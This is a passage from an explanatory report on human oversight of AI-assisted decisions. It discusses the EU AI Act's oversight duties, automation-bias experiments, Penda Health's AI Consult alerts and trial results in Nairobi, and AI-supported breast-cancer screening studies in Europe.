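Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to check every decision, so a bank could leave some loan decisions to the model if it also complied with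 Article 22 of the GDPR.

These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by amending the Act. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's timeline now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the group of high-risk uses that includes credit assessment, so as of December 2026 lenders have about a year to prepare. Under the Act's transitional rules, a scoring system already in use by the start date comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly.

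### Whether people can do what the law asks

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, objects to this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight most of them call for, because they follow bad advice, overrule good advice and introduce their own biases. Worse, the requirement can legitimise a flawed system. An agency can cite the human safeguard when critics object to the algorithm, and blame the employee overseeing it when something goes wrong.

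Before using an algorithm, Green would require an agency to justify the choice and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both. He was writing about governments, but his objection applies equally to banks if the law relies on human oversight there too.

Others think that oversight fails because employers give people an impossible job, and that a better-designed job could work. Faas and colleagues start from four conditions that the philosopher Sarah Sterz and co-authors set for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion reduces) and the intention to do the job properly. The psychologists and computer scientists who checked the AI's marking in the Faas workshops wanted clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a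 worthwhile contribution to make and contact with colleagues. They had more positive experiences when they looked for the AI's weak spots or concentrated on borderline marks. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into 12 design considerations, but have not tested whether an interface built on them helps people catch more errors.

The slider experiment gives this view some support. When Costello and colleagues changed the interface, they also changed the lenders' practical authority to disagree, and payments improved where lenders had knowledge to contribute. This also counts against reading Green as saying that people can't improve on an algorithm's advice at all. But these lenders were protecting their own money and weren't asked to protect customers from unfair scores, which is the job Green doubts people can do.

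The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports him on that job. The professionals had the power to choose any applicant they liked and knew that the AI was discriminating, but they still passed the bias on. They lacked a reason to act, since the researchers paid them for picking high performers and they saw themselves as their employer's representatives.

Articles 14 and 26 would not obviously have helped. The experiment already provided much of what they call for, including a warning, an explanation of each recommendation and the freedom to reject it. The articles do not address bonuses or targets, so a bank could comply with both and still display a ranking of its staff by loans approved on an office screen.

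Removing gender from the model's inputs did reduce gender bias in the professionals' choices, without anyone having to spot a problem. This supports Green's advice to question the system before relying on a person to correct it. The change was not a complete solution, because the bias about nationality came partly from the professionals. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that employers monitor overrides and final decisions for bias. An officer comparing two applicants is unlikely to notice a pattern that only emerges over hundreds of cases.

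Green and the advocates of better design could at least agree on testing. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that oversight works in some settings and fails in many others, so the law should require evidence for each setting. It cites an experiment by the same researchers in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. A bank could run a simple test before December 2027 by giving its officers past applications, some with deliberately biased recommendations, and counting how many of those recommendations they reverse.

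## Traffic-light warnings for clinicians in Lahore and Nairobi

A loan officer looking for biased recommendations gets no help in deciding which ones deserve a second look. Researchers in Lahore and Nairobi have tried to give doctors such help, using warnings coloured like traffic lights. In Lahore, red means that the AI's advice may be wrong, while in Nairobi it means that the clinician may be wrong, because an AI has checked the notes and found a problem.

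The Lahore warning is meant to stop doctors from following bad advice. The Nairobi system reverses the usual roles by having the model review the clinician's initial decision. The clinician still makes the final decision and has to judge whether the model's warning is sound.

### Marking the advice to doubt

Qazi, Ali and colleagues had found that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered AI-trained physicians' scores. They tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained a serious planted error. A randomly chosen group also saw a two-part warning.

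One part of the warning showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other gave a percentage and a colour for the case in hand. To produce these, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to rate their confidence in the recommendation, then averaged the ratings. GPT-5.1 had also made the recommendation. Under Qazi and colleagues' preregistered plan, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

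Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. The score averages all six cases, so if the warnings made no difference where the advice was sound, they added about 15 points on average in the cases where it was wrong.

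Every physician in the warned group saw both the benchmark figure and the colour, so nobody knows which one helped. The figure is the same for every case and requires no extra model ratings, whereas the colour requires three per recommendation. A hospital would want to know whether the figure alone is enough. A high figure might even backfire, as the advertised 96% may have done in the heartbeat experiment.

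A bigger doubt is how well the colours would work when fewer than half of the recommendations are wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it turns red 500 times, and 450 of those warnings are justified. If only 50 are wrong, it turns red 140 times, and only 45 are justified. The raters are equally good in both cases, but about two-thirds of the red lights in the second would be false alarms, and doctors might stop looking at them.

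Planted errors may also be easier for the raters to spot than natural ones. Whatever caused GPT-5.1 to make a mistake when writing advice could also cause it to miss that mistake when rating the advice, which is less of a concern with errors the researchers inserted. Other companies' models might miss some of the same mistakes. A trial using ChatGPT's real mistakes would need many more cases, but it would show whether the light turns red when it should.

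### How AI Consult checks a clinician's notes

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years rather than taking a full medical degree, see most of the patients. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

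In early 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which at first gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, with monthly use rising from 4% to 47%. Clinicians who don't suspect a mistake have no reason to click, and the study warns that overconfident clinicians will ask for help too rarely.

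Clinicians who did click got mostly good advice, but they didn't always reject the bad advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from this period. They found harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. But in 118 encounters, a risk in the clinician's original notes was gone from the final version. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of encounters.

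Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that an internal audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. At a rate of 7.8%, it should have found about eight cases. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the two sets of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards.

Since January 2025 a second version has run in the background of every visit where the clinician has access to it:

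1. The clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to another.
2. The record system sends everything written so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
3. The model checks the notes against instructions that include summaries of clinical guidelines and examples of each colour. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
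4. If the colour is green, a tick appears. If it is yellow, a bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore. If it is red, a pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.
5. The clinician either leaves the decision as it is or changes it, and a change sets off another check.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis. Njeri told NPR about a yellow alert for a four-month-old with what she took to be a cold. The alert advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

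### Setting the thresholds

Penda's staff set the thresholds for AI Consult's alerts by rewording its instructions and changing the examples, then watching how clinicians coped. Unlike many alert systems, it has no numerical cut-off to raise or lower. Staff made missing vital signs a red alert, since a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. They had to be more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because those alerts were reasonable but so frequent that obeying them all would have changed how the clinics worked. They also stopped alerts about children's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely measure.

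The timing of the checks mattered as much. The original plan was to check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and it was awkward to take them back. Moving the checks earlier meant that acknowledging one red alert set off a check of a half-written note, which produced another red alert. Engineers fixed that before launch. The green tick also has a practical purpose, because without it clinicians sat waiting to see whether a warning was coming.

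Clinicians in the 2025 study still received about 155,000 responses, or seven to eight per visit, though most didn't interrupt them. At the start, 45% of their visits produced a red alert on a first check.

### What changed over 39,849 visits

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from late January to mid-April 2025. For the other half it ran silently, so that Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who did not know the study involved an AI tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 of these visits.

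In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits, a large effect for a check that runs in the background. These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool and nearly half of visits with it.

These ratings are rough, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a benefit than to create one, but longer notes could have created one. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote more, so some of these clinicians may have scored better for describing the same care more fully. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

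The alerts had very little effect by themselves. During the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached people individually and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues at resolving red alerts. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

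So the 13% figure reflects the combined effect of the software and a management campaign. A hospital that bought only the software might get results closer to those of the first month. The ranking also gave clinicians a reason to follow the AI even when it was wrong. Cigna's monthly scorecard pushed doctors towards signing quickly, while Penda's ranking pushed clinicians towards better care only to the extent that the red alerts were right.

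Korom and colleagues could test this roughly by comparing the colour of the last check with the physicians' ratings, including for visits where the tool ran silently.

| Rated part of the visit | Errors when the last check was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
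| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours separated worse decisions from better ones for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green, so a green tick did not guarantee sound treatment. A clinician who reads the tick as approval could make errors of omission, like the students who waited for their flight aid to prompt them.

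**Learning from the alerts.** Over the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. The initial alert comes from the first check, before the AI has commented on that part of the visit, so Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes.

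This result is encouraging given the worry about lost skills, but clinicians may partly have learned which details keep the pop-up from appearing. They also had the tool throughout, so the study cannot show whether their better habits would last without it. Pedersen and colleagues did test the effect of removing a tool, in colonoscopy.

Visits were longer, though, at a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Most of the difference came from visits with many checks, where clinicians seem to have been working through the feedback. An extra 3.4 minutes per patient is a lot for a clinician who sees five or six an hour.

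### A trial that counted patients who didn't recover

Ratings of notes can't show whether patients got better. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients treated with AI Consult said on a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and the calls reached only about 40% of patients.

A larger research group therefore ran a randomized trial with patients' recovery as its main outcome. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The group randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no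 part in the trial's design or analysis.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

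Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The odds ratio is the odds of failure with AI Consult divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 favours AI Consult. The raw counts give about 1.08, which means patients did very slightly worse with the AI. But the trial's main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, favours AI Consult.

#### How adjustment reverses the direction

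The reversal can happen simply because the two groups come from different mixes of clinics. Here is an invented example with two clinics, one of which sees sicker patients.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

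The AI cuts the share of patients who fail to recover by a quarter in each clinic. It still looks worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where more people fail to recover with or without it. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The real groups were badly unbalanced in this way. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each clinic and each clinical officer a separate baseline failure rate, then estimates the effect of AI Consult relative to those baselines. The reversal most likely happened because the AI group had more patients from clinics, or clinicians, with high baseline failure rates.

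The adjustment is sensible and was part of the main analysis. The estimates also favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

#### Why the result is null

The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect. If AI Consult made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 13% of such trials. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

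NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the fall in adjusted odds. More patients in the AI group failed to recover, which a reader would not guess from that figure.

The trial was too small to settle whether the tool reduces failures. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13%. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial does make a very large benefit unlikely. It also found no sign of harm, as 14 patients died or were hospitalized in the AI group and 17 in the other. But a trial of this size could miss rare harms.

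### What clinicians did with the red alerts

Expert physicians also examined 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The advice was good by most standards, and much better than the Epic Sepsis Model's.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, the experts must also have objected to many decisions to follow it in part.

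Some of those clinicians may have had reasons the record didn't show, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it. But such a high figure is hard to explain that way, because the experts knew the setting. All six were family physicians with at least ten years of practice in Kenya.

#### Comparison with drug alerts

Ordinary prescribing software warns doctors when two medicines may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these warnings and found that doctors overrode 79.8% of them on average. Rates in individual studies ran from 55.4% to 95.7%. The 2006 review of drug-safety alerts found a similar range, so override rates have hardly changed despite two decades of complaints about alert fatigue.

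Whether AI Consult does better than drug alerts depends on what counts as an override. Clinicians completely rejected 23.2% of its red alerts, far below the override rate for drug alerts, but they fell short of full compliance with 80.5%, which is almost the same as that rate. A drug alert usually contains one recommendation, such as not prescribing a medicine, so the doctor either complies or doesn't. An AI Consult alert may combine suggestions for a test, a further diagnosis and a change of treatment, so a clinician can follow only some of them. The lower figure is probably the fairer comparison, but it doesn't count as an override a case where the clinician took the easiest suggestion and skipped the important one.

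Override rates are also a poor measure of fatigue, since doctors are often right to dismiss an alert. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They argue that a doctor with alert fatigue would dismiss all kinds of alert at similar rates, so a high dismissal rate for one kind may only mean that those alerts are badly designed. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

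By that standard, clinicians in the 2025 study showed little fatigue, because they resolved more red alerts in April than in February. But Penda was coaching and ranking them for most of that time, and seven weeks of coaching and ranking is too short to show what happens when they stop. The 10% of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end. In the survey, some clinicians complained about too many prompts and advice that kept changing during a visit.

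### Why better notes did not become measurably better outcomes

In the trial, the expert panel rated 2,000 sets of notes without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. Notes from clinicians who used the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. If these clinicians made better diagnoses and plans, their patients ought to have recovered more often.

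The simplest explanation is that nearly all the patients recovered anyway. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many illnesses in primary care clear up with little treatment. A clinician who prescribes a needless antibiotic for a cold has made an error, but the cold still goes away. Treating high blood pressure protects people over years, so two weeks is also too short to see the benefit.

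Patients' reports may not reflect good care either. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients seem to have been more satisfied when they left with a prescription. Since the trial measured treatment failure partly by whether patients returned or said they were still ill, a tool that discouraged unnecessary medicines could have improved care without reducing measured treatment failure.

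The notes may have improved more than the care did. The record system let clinicians copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, but a written plan helps a patient only if someone carries it out. Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the specific decisions they measured. Among feverish patients, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with AI Consult and 46% without it. Clinicians with AI Consult were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure, start treating it or refer malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, so the study could have missed modest improvements, but these results don't show the broad gains that the ratings of the notes would suggest.

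The one sign of changed behaviour was that spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents per patient it cost to run the model. The share of feverish patients receiving antibiotics barely changed, so clinicians may have been choosing cheaper ones. The four-cent figure leaves out the cost of building the tool and coaching people to use it.

The comparison group may also have performed unusually well. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, and clinicians from both groups worked in the same buildings and could swap advice. The trial began on 22 April, four days after the earlier study ended, with a new random assignment of clinicians in the same network. Some of those working without AI Consult had therefore probably just spent 11 weeks with it. If they had learned from its alerts, as Korom and colleagues believe, they would have kept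 some of the benefit while working without it, making the tool look less useful.

The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, which probably reduced the tool's effect but made the test closer to ordinary clinic use. Experts approved of more than nine in ten of GPT-4o's alerts, but clinicians fully followed only one in five. A newer model might write better alerts, but most of the unused benefit was in advice that clinicians had already read, or at least clicked past.

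## Breast screening in which AI decides which scans radiologists read

Breast-screening programmes want AI to reduce how much radiologists have to read, whereas AI Consult gave clinicians in Nairobi more to read on every visit. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on scans of healthy women. Many countries are also short of radiologists.

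Three studies in Sweden, Germany and Spain, covering about 600,000 women, found more cancers with AI-supported screening than with the usual method. In Sweden and Spain, radiologists also did far fewer readings. It is less clear how much working time this saves, and whether a programme should leave any scans entirely to the software.

### How radiologists read a screening scan

A screening mammogram is a set of X-rays, normally two of each breast. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists assess every mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe double reading in Germany in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The two radiologists read the mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether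 to recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound.

For every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 scans went to a conference. Doctors recalled 42 women, recommended a biopsy for ten and diagnosed cancer in six. The number of cancers found through screening per 1,000 women is called the cancer detection rate.

A second radiologist finds few extra cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, which means the second radiologist reads more than 2,000 scans for each extra cancer.

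Screening also misses many cancers. German screening detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. Some grew after the scan, but in retrospective studies about 20–30% of interval cancers were already highly suspicious on the scan.

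Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so their number is a better test of a programme than its detection rate. Finding slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, which is called overdiagnosis, raises the detection rate without reducing interval cancers, which fall only if screening finds tumours that would soon have caused symptoms.

### Three ways to divide the scans

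| Design | Scans the AI is confident about | All other scans | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader instead of two | One radiologist reads those with low scores | Two radiologists | Women in Sweden |
| No reader for low-risk scans | The AI declares them normal | Two radiologists | Women in Spain |
| A reader only where the AI is uncertain | The AI clears or recalls the woman | Two radiologists | Past scans from the Netherlands |

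The first two designs apply a threshold to the AI's score, like the rule for the bank or hospital with 1,000 items. In one, a single radiologist still reads the low-scoring scans and may catch a cancer the AI missed. In the other, nobody reads those scans, so a missed cancer is found when the woman notices a lump or returns for her next screening. The third design also lets the AI recall women without a radiologist's agreement.

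AI can also replace one of the two readers on every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials, because they were designed to answer different questions.

### Deferral rules tested on past scans

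Christian Leibig and colleagues proposed a rule called decision referral in 2022. Leibig works at Vara, a German company that sells screening software. The AI scores how suspicious each scan looks, and two thresholds divide the scans into three groups. The AI marks the lowest-scoring group as normal. A radiologist reads the other two groups without help, but if they pass a scan in the highest-scoring group as normal, they get a warning to look again.

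The researchers used past German scans to simulate screening in which AI decides which scans radiologists read. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* reports the results as sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

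The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the two combined did better than either alone, which is complementarity, though only in a simulation. The AI could mark 63% of the scans as normal, and it was more accurate than the radiologists on the scans it decided.

#### Learning where the radiologist is better

Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) learns from past cases how well radiologists do on the same scans as the AI, which a threshold on the AI's confidence does not take into account. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that for each of these cases it needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It doesn't need the images or access to the AI's inner workings, so a hospital could add it to an AI product it had bought.

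Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, choose the rule that maximises a weighted sum:

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much catching a cancer matters relative to sparing a healthy woman a recall. For each score, CoDoC then compares the sum if the AI decides with the sum if the clinician decides.

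In an invented example, a band of scores just below the AI's recall threshold contains 2% of all women with cancer and 1% of all healthy women. Radiologists would recall half of these women with cancer and a tenth of the healthy women. Sending the scans to radiologists therefore raises sensitivity by one percentage point and lowers specificity by 0.1 points. If the two measures are weighted equally, CoDoC defers to the radiologists.

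Suppose a band of very low scores contains 0.1% of the women with cancer and 30% of the healthy women. If radiologists would recall half of these women with cancer and 3% of these healthy women, deferring to them raises sensitivity by 0.05 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.9. A programme that weights the two measures equally would therefore let the AI decide. It would send these scans to a radiologist only if it valued a point of sensitivity more than 18 times as highly as a point of specificity.

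Cancers are so rare that the past data may contain too few to locate the thresholds reliably. The British data used to fit the rule had 243 cancers among 12,169 cases, and many pairs of thresholds could fit such data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the data across neighbouring scores before working out at which scores to defer.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the rule on scans from 25,856 other British women. When CoDoC deferred to the usual double reading, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% and sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 67.6% for double reading alone. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer confirmed within 39 months. Clinicians would have had about two-thirds less reading to do.

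CoDoC can't improve results with every AI product. In a parallel test on tuberculosis X-rays, no deferral rule based on the AI's scores could have significantly improved results for two of five commercial systems.

#### Deferring on uncertainty

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands separated two things that a single score combines, the AI's estimate of how likely cancer is and the certainty of that estimate. Verboom argues in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the estimated likelihood of cancer is not always a good guide to how certain the estimate is.

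The measure that worked best was entropy. If p is the AI's average estimate of the probability that the most suspicious region is malignant, then:

uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The AI's uncertainty is 0 when it puts the probability of cancer at 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. If the uncertainty is above a set limit, two radiologists read the scan. Otherwise the AI clears or recalls the woman according to its malignancy score.

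The researchers set the limits on half of 41,469 past scans and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38% of the scans. Detection was 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 6.7 under double reading, and recalls were almost unchanged. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the scans it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest. It would have confidently cleared one woman whose cancer the radiologists had found.

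When Verboom and colleagues ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists only the scans with the highest malignancy scores, radiologists had to read 91% of scans to match double reading. That may be a weakness of the AI they used, because the Spanish trial also selected scans by score alone and left far more of them unread.

None of these simulations could show how radiologists would behave under the new rules. Old records also don't reliably show whether a woman had cancer when only the AI found her scan suspicious, because nobody recalled her for tests. To find out, researchers had to let the AI affect real decisions.

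### One reader for most women in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Transpara, a commercial AI product, scored each scan in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on scans scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

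*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
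| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The small rise in recalls could be due to chance. Fewer readings are unlikely to explain the increase in detection, so it presumably came from the AI's scores and marks. The trial had no group in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help, so it cannot show how many more cancers a second radiologist would have found in the scans that only one read.

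The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less reading, and the upper end of the interval falls just inside that limit. This is good evidence that AI-supported screening did not miss many more cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial did count fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

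The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the next two years. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. Most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light later or never, but finding them still raises sensitivity.

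Finding a cancer early can still save a life after the two-year period ends. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, but they were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. About half of those were high-grade, for which overtreatment is less of a concern. The next screening rounds should help show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier and how many were overdiagnosed.

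All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez warns that results may therefore differ elsewhere. A less experienced radiologist reading alone might well miss more.

### A warning after the radiologist has decided

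Germany's PRAIM study used routine screening to test a version of Leibig's decision referral in which radiologists still read every scan. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Vara's software tagged 57% of scans as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist using the software judged a scan normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a warning called the safety net appeared and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the assessment or reject the warning.

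Among the 260,739 women screened with AI support, the software found 3,959 scans suspicious enough for a warning. It showed the warning on the 2,233 scans where a radiologist had seen nothing wrong. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

About one warning in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, and warnings appeared on fewer than 1% of scans. Alerts this rare and useful are unlikely to cause alert fatigue. The design resembles cognitive forcing, which did not help the doctors listening to heartbeats, but the AI in that study was always wrong by the end. In PRAIM, the AI's warnings merited a second look and showed radiologists which part of the scan to check.

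The radiologists still rejected more than half of the AI's warnings. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know whether those rejections spared healthy women needless tests or led to more missed cancers, and plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

Overall, radiologists using AI detected 6.7 cancers and made 37.4 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 and 38.3 without AI. These figures are adjusted, which matters because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to get through the scans tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had better tools for examining suspicious scans. The group without AI therefore received more than its share of suspicious scans.

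The raw detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000 women. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for which radiologists had read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. The correction goes in the expected direction, and the warnings give it some independent support, since the 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the estimated gain of 1.0. But in many cases only one of the two radiologists was using the AI, so the other might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

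### Scans that nobody reads

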